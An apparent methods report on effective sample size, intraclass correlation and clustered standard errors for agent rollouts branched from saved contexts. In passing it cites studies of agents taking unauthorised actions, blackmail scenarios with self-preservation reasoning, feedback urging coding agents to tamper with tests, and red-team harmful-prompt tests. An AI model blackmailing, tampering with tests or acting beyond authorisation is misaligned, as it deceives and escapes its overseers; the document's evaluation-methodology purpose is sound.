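# Effective sample size and grouped resampling for rollouts that share a starting context

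## How many runs come to start from one saved context

The effective sample size of a set of observations is the number of independent observations that would give an estimate the same precision. If the observations are independent, it equals their count. But observations often come in groups whose members resemble one another, such as pupils in one class or patients of one surgeon. The effective sample size is then smaller, sometimes far smaller, and an analyst who uses the plain count overstates the certainty of the results. Grouped resampling measures uncertainty while keeping the members of each group together. Both ideas are old, but researchers who evaluate AI agents need them because they now produce large numbers of runs that start from the same saved context. A hundred such runs can give an estimate only as precise as one from fifteen or twenty independent runs.

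### Agents, randomness and rollouts

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A language-model agent is a model connected to tools. The model writes an action, such as a search query or a command, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads before its next action. These runs can be long. Canale and Soulis built a simulated back office of an online shop for *ReplayRCA* (2026), and the failed runs they selected for study took 66 steps on average, with the longest taking 152.

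The program usually picks tokens randomly, and a setting called temperature controls this. At zero, it always takes the most probable token. Above zero, as *LLMbench* (2026) explains, it draws from the model's probability distribution, so the same prompt yields different text each time. In an agent these differences compound, because a slightly different search query early on changes what the agent reads for the rest of the run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that results varied between runs with identical settings even at temperature zero. For one pairing of model and agent software, the variation was higher at zero (1.2%) than at temperature 0.6 (0.7%). The paper warns that a gain of three percentage points on a single run may be only noise.

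In this report, a context is everything the agent has seen at one decision point, together with the state of its environment (files, databases, messages already sent). A rollout is one continuation of the run from a context to an end that a person or a program can score. The score is a number assigned to that end, often 1 if some event happened and 0 if it didn't. An arm is the set of rollouts that an evaluator runs under one condition.

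### Saving a context and branching from it

Suppose an agent has taken an unauthorised action, and an evaluator suspects that one sentence in its instructions caused it. The evaluator can save the state from just before the action, restore it for each rollout, and let the same model finish the task, many times with the sentence and many times without it, scoring how each rollout ends. This is a better test than rerunning the whole task with and without the sentence, because many fresh runs will never reach the same decision.

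Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, divide what a snapshot needs into the environment, the history visible to the agent, and the state of the running processes, which includes the current position in any stream of random numbers. They then tested snapshots that lacked this position. In an environment where tools failed at random, they restored each of 24 saved states five times. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the uninterrupted run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. Once the snapshot also held the position in the random stream, every restored copy matched the original run. Agreement among copies is therefore weak evidence of a faithful restoration, and an evaluator also needs to compare them with the uninterrupted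 run. It is still unknown how much such a fault would affect a real study, because a fixed script chose the actions in this test, with no language model involved, and the final grade never changed.

There are two common ways to restore a state. One is to load a saved copy. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026), the software does this, restores the tools and memory to match, and can then insert a different user reply. The other is to replay the recorded actions from the beginning, with no model choosing them. Canale and Soulis do this in a deterministic environment and check that every observation is byte-for-byte identical before they change anything.

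A counterfactual rollout changes one thing, which can be an action, an observation or a sentence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled the text that follows a partial chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) to measure what a given sentence contributes. In scenarios where a model may resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little causal effect on the outcome.

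The unchanged arm needs fresh rollouts too, even though the evaluator already has one recorded run of it. Canale and Soulis took failed runs, picked a step at random, repeated the agent's original action there and let the agent carry on. The agent succeeded in 27.7% of these continuations. An evaluator who compared repaired runs with the recorded failures would have credited the repair with successes that happen without it. To correct for this, they use a "paired placebo", in which the original action goes through the same process of restoring and continuing as the replacement.

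The same model then continues with the same settings until it finishes or runs out of steps, and a checker scores the result. In the simulated shop, the checker is a program that compares refunds, cancellations, stock movements and e-mails with the correct ones. Canale and Soulis ran five continuations in each arm and took the difference between the two success rates as the effect of the replacement action.

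Tens or hundreds of saved contexts can produce thousands of rollouts. Thirteen models each proposed one repair for each of 62 failed runs, and at five continuations per repair this makes about 4,000 rollouts in the changed arm alone. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a study by Min and colleagues that took 590 points at which an agent's history had been shortened to a summary and ran three to five continuations from each point in each of two arms, for a total of at least 3,540 rollouts. Evaluators reuse contexts partly because another rollout from a saved context requires only the remainder of a run, while a new context requires a whole run plus the work of finding a decision worth saving. They also need several rollouts per arm because the model's behavior is random, and one rollout per arm cannot separate the effect of a change from chance.

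### Three published uses

Some studies that branch an agent's run, or intervene partway through one, do only one rollout per branch or intervention. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. For each document the agent had read, they deleted it from the search results, replayed the rest of the search once at temperature zero, and compared the replay with the original run. Across 23,322 such observations from a sample of 1,000 questions, about 36% of the documents helped the agent but were of no use to a reader given only the question and that document. Because they replayed each deletion only once, any randomness that remained at temperature zero could affect the result for a single document.

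*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) branches a simulated physics puzzle in which a red ball dropped on a catapult should throw a green ball into a basket. The simulation runs until the green ball is in the air, then continues unchanged, with a black ball removed, or with the red ball made smaller. In one layout, removing the black ball spoiled the throw but shrinking the red ball did not. In another, only shrinking the red ball spoiled it. The simulator is deterministic, so one continuation per branch is enough here, but the reversal warns that in noisier settings, too, a change that has an effect in one context may have none in the next.

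*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) examines when in a run an intervention helps or harms, without using saved states. The software intervenes at random at eligible decisions, and the study compares decisions with and without an intervention across many complete runs. On coding problems, feedback that urged an agent to tamper with the tests raised rule violations by an estimated 9.4 percentage points when one attempt remained and by 3.3 points after the first failed attempt, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. This design avoids the difficulties of restoring saved states, but it gives averages over groups of decisions, whereas branching can examine a single decision closely.

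### The ten-context example

The following data are invented and small enough to check by hand. An evaluator has saved ten contexts in which an agent might take an unauthorised action. From each context, the evaluator runs ten rollouts with the context unchanged (the original arm) and ten with one sentence removed (the changed arm). A rollout scores 1 if the agent takes the unauthorised action and 0 otherwise.

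| Context | Unauthorised actions in 10 rollouts, original arm | Unauthorised actions in 10 rollouts, changed arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 40 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

The original arm's 100 scores sum to 40, so their mean is 40%. This mean is an estimate. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, describes an evaluation as an experiment whose result is a noisy measurement of some underlying quantity. The remaining statistics describe how noisy the estimate is.

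The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. For scores of 0 and 1 with mean *p*, it equals *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. This describes the scatter of single rollouts. To estimate how far the mean would move if someone repeated the whole study, the evaluator needs the standard error. For *n* independent scores, this is √(variance/*n*), here √(0.24/100) ≈ 0.049, or about five percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every score.

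With a reasonably large sample, a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above, which gives about 30% to 50% for the original arm. The 95% means that if many evaluators repeated the study and each computed an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value, provided the assumptions behind the standard error held.

The bootstrap estimates the interval by resampling instead of using a formula. A computer draws 100 scores at random from the 100 observed ones, putting each back before drawing the next, so some scores appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the mean of the new set and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of those means is the interval, which for the original arm is again roughly 30% to 50%. The method is popular because it works the same way for medians, ratios and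 other quantities whose standard errors are hard to derive. The ordinary bootstrap treats every score as an independent draw.

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A small p-value does not imply a large effect. In *Bridge Evidence*, the correlation between a document's usefulness to the agent and its usefulness to the isolated reader was −0.026, with a p-value of about 0.00009. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that this correlation accounts for only about 0.07% of the variance.

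Many evaluators would now pool the rollouts, ignoring which context each one came from, and compare 40 out of 100 with 26 out of 100. The difference is 14 percentage points. Its standard error combines the variances of the two arms:

√(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.26 × 0.74/100) = √0.004324 ≈ 0.066

Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a *z* statistic of about 2.13, and the two-sided p-value (which counts large differences in either direction) is about 0.03. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 1 to 27 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the interval excludes zero. Based on this analysis, the evaluator would report that removing the sentence makes unauthorised actions less frequent.

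The calculation treated the 200 rollouts as 200 independent results, but they come from only ten contexts, and rollouts from the same context tend to have similar outcomes. The following sections test whether the result holds.

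## Deciding what counts as an independent observation

Whether two rollouts from one context are independent depends on what the evaluator already knows. Suppose the true rate of unauthorised actions for context 4 of the ten-context example, in the original arm, is the 60% observed. Each rollout restarts from the same state and makes its own random draws, so for an evaluator who knows this rate, seeing an unauthorised action in one rollout leaves the chance of one in the next at 60%.

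Now suppose a colleague picks one of the ten contexts at random and doesn't reveal which. The chance that the first rollout contains an unauthorised action is 40%, the average of the ten rates. If it does contain one, the context probably has a high rate, and the chance for a second rollout from the same context rises to 75.5%. The two rollouts are correlated because they share a rate that the evaluator doesn't know.

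### The context-effect model

Let *Y*ᵢⱼ be the score of rollout *j* from context *i*. The model splits the score into three parts:

score = overall mean + context effect + rollout noise

*Y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

The overall mean μ is the average rate across the population of contexts. The context effect *a*ᵢ is the context's own rate, *p*ᵢ, minus μ. The noise *e*ᵢⱼ is the rest of the score. For scores of 0 and 1, it equals 1 − *p*ᵢ when the event happens and −*p*ᵢ when it doesn't, so it averages zero within every context and has variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* uses the same model for test questions, with μ and *a*ᵢ merged into one mean per question.

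Write τ² for the variance of the context effects and σ² for the average variance of the noise. The covariance of two scores is the average product of their distances from the overall mean. For two rollouts from the same context,

Cov(*Y*ᵢ₁, *Y*ᵢ₂) = E[(*a*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ₁)(*a*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ₂)] = E[*a*ᵢ²] + E[*a*ᵢ*e*ᵢ₂] + E[*a*ᵢ*e*ᵢ₁] + E[*e*ᵢ₁*e*ᵢ₂] = τ²

where E stands for the average over the population of contexts and over all random draws. The two terms that mix a context effect with noise are zero, because the noise averages zero in every context, whatever its rate. The product of the two noises also averages zero, because the rollouts make separate random draws. Only τ² survives. For rollouts from two independently drawn contexts, even that term vanishes. It vanishes too if one holds the context fixed, since *a*ᵢ is then a constant and has no variance.

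The example gives a check. Suppose again that the observed rates are the true ones and that the ten contexts are the whole population. Two rollouts from one randomly picked context both contain an unauthorised action with a probability equal to the average of the squared rates, 0.302. If the rollouts were uncorrelated, this would be 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. The difference, 0.142, is the covariance, and it equals the variance of the ten rates. (The share of the total variance that lies between contexts is the intraclass correlation, which the next section uses to compute the effective sample size.)

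The derivation assumes that the rollouts make separate draws, but software can break this assumption. If a snapshot restores the position in a random number stream, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend for a faithful copy, the same tool failures may occur at the same steps in every rollout. An evaluator who wants independent rollouts should check the restored state first, then give each rollout a fresh random seed. A cache that returns one stored reply to several rollouts also breaks the assumption.

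Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the problem either. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the noise within each question but triples the variance between questions to 1/4.

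### Two estimands in one data set

The 40% in the original arm can estimate either the average rate in these ten contexts or μ, the average rate in the population of contexts they represent. Its standard error depends on which of the two it estimates, because each implies a different way of repeating the study.

For the rate in these ten contexts, a repetition would use the same saved states and run new rollouts. Only the noise would change. With *m* contexts and *k* rollouts from each, the variance of the mean is σ²/(*mk*). For the population rate, a repetition would also draw new contexts. The mean score in one context then has variance τ² + σ²/*k*, and the average over *m* contexts has variance

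τ²/*m* + σ²/(*mk*)

To estimate the standard error for these ten contexts, the evaluator computes *p*(1 − *p*) from each observed rate. The ten values are 0, 0.09, 0.16, 0.24, 0.24, 0.16, 0.09, 0, 0 and 0, and they sum to 0.98. Dividing each value by 9 gives the estimated variance of that context's mean. (The divisor is 9 instead of 10 because the rate is itself an estimate from ten rollouts.) The standard error of the average is therefore

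(1/10) × √(0.98/9) ≈ 0.033

For the population rate, the evaluator can treat the ten observed rates as ten observations and forget the individual rollouts. The squared distances of the rates from 0.40 sum to 1.42, so their sample variance is 1.42/9 ≈ 0.158, and the standard error is

√(0.158/10) ≈ 0.126

This needs no separate term for noise, because noise has already contributed to the scatter of the observed rates.

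The pooled formula from the previous section gave 0.049, which is right for neither estimand. It divides a variance of 0.24 by 100. That variance is the sum of 0.098, the average variance within a context, and 0.142, the variance between the observed rates. If the conclusion concerns only these ten contexts, the evaluator should leave out the 0.142. If it concerns the population, the evaluator should include the 0.142 but divide it by ten, because only ten contexts were drawn. The pooled formula would suit a study that drew 100 contexts at random and ran one rollout from each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* also warns against pooling repeated answers to one question, because they are not independent draws.

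### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication, which Hurlbert (1984) defines as testing for an effect with a measure of error that does not fit the hypothesis. In *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, he reviewed 176 experimental studies and found it in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests.

One of Hurlbert's examples compares how quickly maple leaves decompose at depths of one metre and ten metres in a lake. A researcher fills sixteen mesh bags with leaves, puts eight at each depth, and weighs what is left after a month. If the researcher spreads the eight bags along the one-metre line, the results show how much decomposition varies from place to place at that depth. If all eight lie at one spot, they are repeated measurements of a single experimental unit, the location, and show only how much bags at that spot differ.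 Hurlbert writes that a significance test comparing the two piles of bags is still legitimate, but it can only establish a difference between two spots. Two spots at the same depth might have differed as much.

Ten rollouts from one context are like Hurlbert's eight bags at one spot. Adding more makes the estimate for that context more precise but gives no information about how much contexts differ. Hurlbert also stresses that the fault lies in the combination of design and analysis. Placing all the bags together is fine if the researcher only wants to know about that spot, just as running a thousand rollouts from one context is fine for studying that one decision.

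Herbert Clark had made a similar criticism of psycholinguistics in 1973, which he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Experimenters tested a limited set of words on a sample of people, accounted for variation between people but not between words, and then drew conclusions about language in general. An evaluator who uses 0.033 and then writes about the agent's behavior in general makes the same mistake with contexts.

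### Are the contexts fixed or sampled?

Hurlbert's argument might suggest that an analyst should always choose the larger unit to be safe. Many economists have followed this rule by computing clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups such as states, whenever members of a group might share an unobserved influence. The context-effect model seems to require clustering too, because rollouts from the same context share *a*ᵢ.

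In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that the decision to cluster should depend on how the observations entered the sample and how the researcher assigned the treatment. They say correlation within groups is not by itself a reason to cluster, and clustering unnecessarily can make confidence intervals far too wide. If a survey samples people at random from a whole country, the ordinary standard error of the average income is correct, even though people in the same state have similar incomes.

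Abadie, Athey and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data in an earlier version of the paper (2017). They created ten million individuals in 100 groups, with a treatment effect of +1 in half of the groups and −1 in the other half, and sampled about 1% of the individuals at random. In one sample, the ordinary standard error was 0.004 and the clustered one was 0.100. Over 10,000 repeated samples, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect about 95% of the time, while the clustered intervals were too wide and contained it more often. The sample already included all 100 groups, so drawing another could not have added a new group.

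They accept two reasons for clustering. Either the population of interest includes groups that the sample missed, or the researcher assigned the treatment to whole groups. In the ten-context example, the evaluator ran both arms from every context, so the assignment gives no reason to cluster. The assignment would give a reason if the evaluator had run five contexts only with the sentence and the other five only without it. The difference between the arms would then depend on which contexts were assigned to which arm, and the context would be the unit even for a conclusion about just these ten.

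More analysis of the scores cannot show whether the ten contexts are the only ones that matter. The sample shows how much groups differ but, as Abadie and colleagues point out, not what fraction of the groups it covers. The evaluator has to know this from how the contexts were collected.

Abadie and colleagues show that if the researcher drew a fraction *q* of all the groups of interest, the correct variance is *q* times the variance for a sample that covers every group, plus (1 − *q*) times the usual clustered variance. Sampling theory gives the same weights for a simple mean. If the evaluator drew the ten contexts at random from a list of 20 and wants the average rate on that list, *q* is 0.5 and the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.00109 + 0.5 × 0.01578) ≈ 0.092.

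| What the conclusion covers | What a repeated study would draw again | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| These ten contexts | Rollouts | 0.033 | 34% to 46% |
| A list of 20 contexts, ten of them drawn at random | Rollouts and the choice of ten | 0.092 | 22% to 58% |
| A large population of contexts | Rollouts and contexts | 0.126 | 15% to 65% |

The intervals use the multiplier 1.96, which is too small for only ten contexts, so even the wider ones are somewhat too narrow.

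The fixed view suits handpicked contexts. Suppose an evaluator saved these ten because the agent had misbehaved there before, and wants to know whether a new version of the agent still does. No random process produced the list, so it is unclear what drawing the contexts again would mean. The standard error of 0.126 assumes such a draw, whereas 0.033 describes the variation from running the agent again from the same ten contexts, which the evaluator could do. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* instead treats test questions as a sample from an infinite, unseen population, because the aim is to measure an underlying skill. That convention is reasonable for a broad benchmark but hard to defend for ten handpicked incidents.

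But the fixed view only supports conclusions about the fixed contexts, such as "In these ten contexts, the agent took an unauthorised action in 40% of rollouts." The claim "The agent takes an unauthorised action 40% of the time when it has the opportunity" also covers contexts that the evaluator never ran, and the standard error of 0.033 doesn't include any uncertainty about those. An author who wants to make the general claim needs at least the larger standard error.

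Even that may not be enough, since a standard error doesn't correct for a biased choice of contexts. If the evaluator looked for contexts where the agent had misbehaved, 40% is probably too high for ordinary use, and adding more contexts chosen the same way would shrink the standard error without removing the bias. Some evidence suggests that safety tests often differ from ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the prompts in two widely used sets of harmful requests with about 9,000 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and only 0.057 to the real queries. Kaur notes, though, that those queries represent ordinary use and that the test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write.

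### Four of 328 prompts

The choice of unit changes what a published number means. In 2023, Anthropic reported in the model card for its Claude 2 model (a document that describes a model and its test results) that it had tried 328 harmful prompts. In four cases, the model's output was more harmful than a fixed refusal used for comparison. Gizmodo reported the same two figures at the time. According to Kaur, the card also states that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt at temperature 1, for a total of 1,640 responses.

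Four of the 328 prompts (1.2%) led to a flag. Kaur treats the prompts as independent and computes an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for this share. The share of responses that were harmful is a different quantity, and it can't be calculated from the published figures because they omit the number of harmful responses. If a flag meant that at least one of a prompt's five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, which gives a per-response rate of 0.24% to 1.22%. If the flag depended on an average or a majority, some of the other 324 prompts may also have produced harmful responses. Kaur mentions one flagged prompt where the attack worked in about half of the sampled responses, so responses to the same prompt did vary.

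The per-context and per-rollout rates can also change by different amounts. Suppose the evaluator in the ten-context example flagged every context with at least one unauthorised action in ten rollouts. The same seven contexts would be flagged in the original and changed arms, so the per-context rate would stay at 70% while the per-rollout rate fell from 40% to 26%. This per-context rate also depends on the number of rollouts. A context with a true rate of 10% has a 41% chance of being flagged after five rollouts and a 65% chance after ten, so two studies with different numbers of rollouts can report different rates for identical behavior.

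Kaur considers the per-response rate more relevant to deployment because users receive responses, not prompts. This seems right for ordinary users. But an attacker who can resend a prompt until it works cares more about whether any of several responses is harmful, which the per-prompt rate comes closer to measuring. Either rate can be worth publishing, provided its numerator and denominator count the same thing and the report gives the number of responses per prompt.

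The sample size also depends on how the conclusion is worded. Anthropic's announcement of Claude 2 described an internal test on a "large representative set of harmful prompts", though these may not be the same 328. Calling a set representative makes a claim about other prompts, so the sample size for that claim is the number of prompts, however many responses the developer sampled from each.

### How to name the unit

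An evaluator can settle the unit before looking at any scores, by writing down three facts about the study.

What counts as an independent observation depends partly on what was drawn at random, through an actual random step such as a program picking contexts from a log or a fresh seed for each rollout. If the evaluator chose the contexts by hand, only the rollouts are random draws. How the arms were assigned also matters, because contexts that each received only one arm must count as whole units.

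Rollouts from one context share a history and an environment, and they may also share a seed or a cached reply. Kaur gives the example of an expert who sends a model a hundred attacks, adapting each one to the last response. The whole campaign is one trial, and a second trial would mean starting over with a different operator or seed and nothing carried over. Contexts can also share a source. If the evaluator cut all ten from three long runs, the run may be the proper unit.

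The independent unit depends on which contexts the conclusion covers, so the evaluator should write the concluding sentence in advance. If it covers only the saved contexts, and both arms ran from each of them, the unit is the rollout, and the analysis compares rollouts within the same context. If it also covers other contexts, the unit is the context, or the larger group if contexts belong to one.

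An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about a population of contexts has to sample contexts from it at random. Otherwise, the evaluator has to limit the conclusions to the contexts at hand. The following sections assume that the evaluator in the ten-context example drew the contexts independently and at random from a large log of decisions and wants to draw conclusions about the whole log. Each context is therefore one independent observation, and the sample size is ten.

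## Computing the effective sample size

The contexts are the independent observations, but the ten-context example holds more information than a study with one rollout per context, because ten rollouts give a better estimate of a context's rate than one does. The effective sample size behind the 40% is therefore between 10, the number of contexts, and 100, the number of rollouts. Its exact value depends on how similar rollouts from the same context are.

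### The design effect and its ceiling

The context-effect model splits the variance of a score into τ², the variance between contexts, and σ², the average variance of the noise within a context. The intraclass correlation (ICC), written ρ, is the share that lies between contexts:

ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

It is also the correlation between two rollouts from one context, since their covariance is τ² and each has variance τ² + σ².

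Take *C* contexts with *K* rollouts from each. The mean of all *CK* scores has variance

τ²/*C* + σ²/(*CK*) = (*K*τ² + σ²)/(*CK*)

If every rollout had come from its own randomly drawn context, the variance would be (τ² + σ²)/(*CK*). The ratio of the two is the design effect, a term that the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965:

design effect = (*K*τ² + σ²)/(τ² + σ²) = *K*ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1 + (*K* − 1)ρ

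Dividing the number of rollouts by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = *CK*/(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, every context has the same rate, the design effect is 1, and the effective sample size is the full 100 rollouts. If ρ is 1, rollouts from one context always get the same score, the design effect is *K*, and the effective sample size is the number of contexts. *GYROval* (2026) came close to the second case. It gave language models 225 short scenarios about cultural values, 30 times each at temperature zero, and the answers to any one scenario hardly varied. The effective sample size of the 6,750 runs was therefore about 225, and treating them as independent would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30.

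Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *K* shows what happens as rollouts accumulate:

effective sample size = *C*/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K*)

The term (1 − ρ)/*K* shrinks towards zero as *K* grows, so the effective size approaches *C*/ρ but never exceeds it. With ten contexts and a ρ of 0.5, even a million rollouts per context are equivalent to no more than 20 independent ones.

Medical researchers who randomise whole hospital units use this ceiling in reverse. The planners of *A multicomponent family support intervention in intensive care units* needed 139 independent people per arm and assumed an ICC of 0.03. Multiplying the two gives 4.2, so they needed at least five units per arm, however many people each unit could enrol. (How many rollouts are worth buying below the ceiling is a question of cost, which the next section takes up.)

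### Estimating ρ from the scores

The usual estimate of ρ comes from a one-way analysis of variance, which computes two mean squares. The between-context mean square is *K* times the sample variance of the context rates. In the original arm, that variance is 1.42/9.

The within-context mean square measures how far scores lie from their own context's rate. For ten scores of 0 and 1 with rate *p*, the squared distances sum to 10*p*(1 − *p*). The values of *p*(1 − *p*) for the ten contexts sum to 0.98, so the total is 10 × 0.98 = 9.8. The divisor is 90 because each context has ten scores and estimating its rate takes one degree of freedom.

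| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between-context mean square | 10 × 1.42/9 | 1.578 |
| Within-context mean square, which estimates σ² | 9.8/90 | 0.109 |
| Estimate of τ² | (1.578 − 0.109)/10 | 0.147 |
| Estimate of ρ | 0.147/(0.147 + 0.109) | 0.574 |
| Design effect | 1 + 9 × 0.574 | 6.17 |
| Effective sample size | 100/6.17 | 16.2 |
| Ceiling | 10/0.574 | 17.4 |

The third line includes a subtraction because noise would scatter the observed rates even if all contexts had the same true rate. On average, the between-context mean square equals *K*τ² + σ², so the evaluator has to subtract σ² before dividing by *K*. *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* gives the same formulas for medical trials. The method was designed for continuous measurements, but according to *Neighborhood clustering of non-communicable diseases*, earlier research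 found that it also performs well for yes-or-no outcomes.

The 100 rollouts in the original arm therefore have an effective sample size of 16.2, which is close to the maximum for this number of contexts. Running 100 rollouts from each context instead of ten would raise it only to 17.3.

An evaluator can also compute the effective size without ρ, by comparing two estimates of the variance of the mean. The ten context rates give 0.158/10 = 0.0158, and the pooled formula gives 0.24/100 = 0.0024. Their ratio is 6.57, so the effective size is 100/6.57 = 15.2 instead of 16.2.

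Both calculations use 0.0158 as the variance of the mean but assign different variances to a single score. The direct ratio uses 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, the variance around the sample mean. Scores lie closer to the sample mean than to the true mean, so this figure is too small on average, by exactly the variance of the mean. The analysis of variance gives 0.147 + 0.109 = 0.256, which includes the missing 0.016. With scores of 0 and 1 and equal numbers of rollouts per context, the two effective sample sizes always differ by exactly one. Either is acceptable if the report names the method.

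For yes-or-no outcomes, some statistical software reports an ICC on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). This ICC comes from a logistic model with a random effect for each context and a noise variance fixed at π²/3 ≈ 3.29. It can't replace the ICC of the scores themselves, which is needed to compute the design effect of a rate.

### A standard error that needs no ρ

For the standard error alone, there is no need to estimate ρ. The clustered standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends for questions that come in groups, works directly from the scores. The evaluator subtracts the overall mean from every score, adds up the results within each context, squares the ten totals and sums the squares. The square root of this sum, divided by the number of rollouts *n*, is the standard error:

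SE = (1/*n*) × √(Σᵢ(Σⱼ(*Y*ᵢⱼ − *Ȳ*))²)

where *Ȳ* is the overall mean. In the original arm, context 1 had 10 unauthorised actions where the average is 4, so its total is +6. The other totals are +5, +4, +2, 0, −2, −3, −4, −4 and −4. Their squares sum to 142, and √142/100 ≈ 0.119.

The previous section found 0.126 for the same quantity because it used the sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of contexts. The formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* divides by the number of contexts itself. The difference is negligible with hundreds of contexts, but with ten, the evaluator should multiply the formula's result by √(10/9), which gives 0.126.

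When scores in a context are correlated, their distances from the mean tend to have the same sign and add up in the total, whereas unrelated scores have distances that largely cancel, giving a result close to the ordinary standard error. The formula therefore accounts for whatever correlation is present, and it also works with fractional scores. It assumes that the contexts are independent and is unreliable when there are few of them.

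*Adding Error Bars to Evals* compares clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, while MGSM poses each mathematics question in ten languages. We calculated the last column by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio of clustered to ordinary standard error, assuming the models answered every question.

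| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but only about a third of its effective sample size. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, compared with three or four in RACE-H, and the ratios of questions to effective sample size also imply a higher correlation within its passages.

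When groups are very small, even a strong correlation has little effect on the effective sample size. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people write prompts and compare two models' answers. Few prompts occur more than once, and allowing for correlation within prompts barely changed the standard errors, with a median ratio of adjusted to unadjusted errors of 1.000.

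### Correlations measured in models and agents

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical ICC range of 0.01 to 0.10 for trials of teaching methods for health professionals, where the groups are clinical sites or courses. Repeated runs of a language model on the same input usually have a much higher ICC.

Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured the intraclass correlation (ICC) of repeated ratings from models used as judges. Seven open-weight models rated whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item at temperature 0.7. The study used three prompts and 150 items from the VerifyBench benchmark. Across the 21 combinations of model and prompt, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings of one item had an effective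 sample size between 1.07 and 1.81.

More ratings would hardly have helped. For the most correlated judge under the benchmark's own prompt, Zhang and Martinez project from the ICC at ten ratings that collecting twenty would raise the effective number of ratings from 1.116 to 1.123, with a ceiling of 1.130. They also had the models rate each item's difficulty to see whether difficulty explained why some items produced consistent errors. For most models, it accounted for less than 15% of the excess variance.

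They computed the design effect separately for items with correct and incorrect answers. A perfect judge accepts every correct answer and rejects every incorrect one, so pooling the items would make its ratings appear almost completely correlated within items just because the judge is accurate. The same problem arose in *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, which compared two groups of prompts. The design effect was 3.83 when computed within each group and 5.35 when computed across both, because pooling counted the difference between the groups as variation among prompts.

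The closest measurements for agents come from Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They ran two models with web search 64 times on each of the 165 questions in the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require several steps and often several tools. They also ran eight model configurations 64 times on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining information from several documents.

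| Benchmark | Questions | ICC, GPT-4o with search | ICC, GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (easiest) | 53 | 0.561 | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 | 86 | 0.662 | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 (hardest) | 26 | 0.304 | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | 50 | 0.735 | 0.496 |

The other six configurations on FRAMES had ICCs between 0.617 and 0.713. The ρ of 0.57 in the ten-context example is therefore realistic for agents. At an ICC of 0.735, the 3,200 runs of GPT-4o on FRAMES are equivalent to about 68 independent runs.

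Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ICC as a sign of a reliable evaluation, because the agent then behaves consistently on each question. But a high ICC also means that repeated runs add little information when estimating an average success rate. The ICC also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty, so it does not describe the agent alone. GPT-4o solved only 6.6% of the level 3 tasks, so its success rate could not vary much between questions, which helps explain its low ICC of 0.304.

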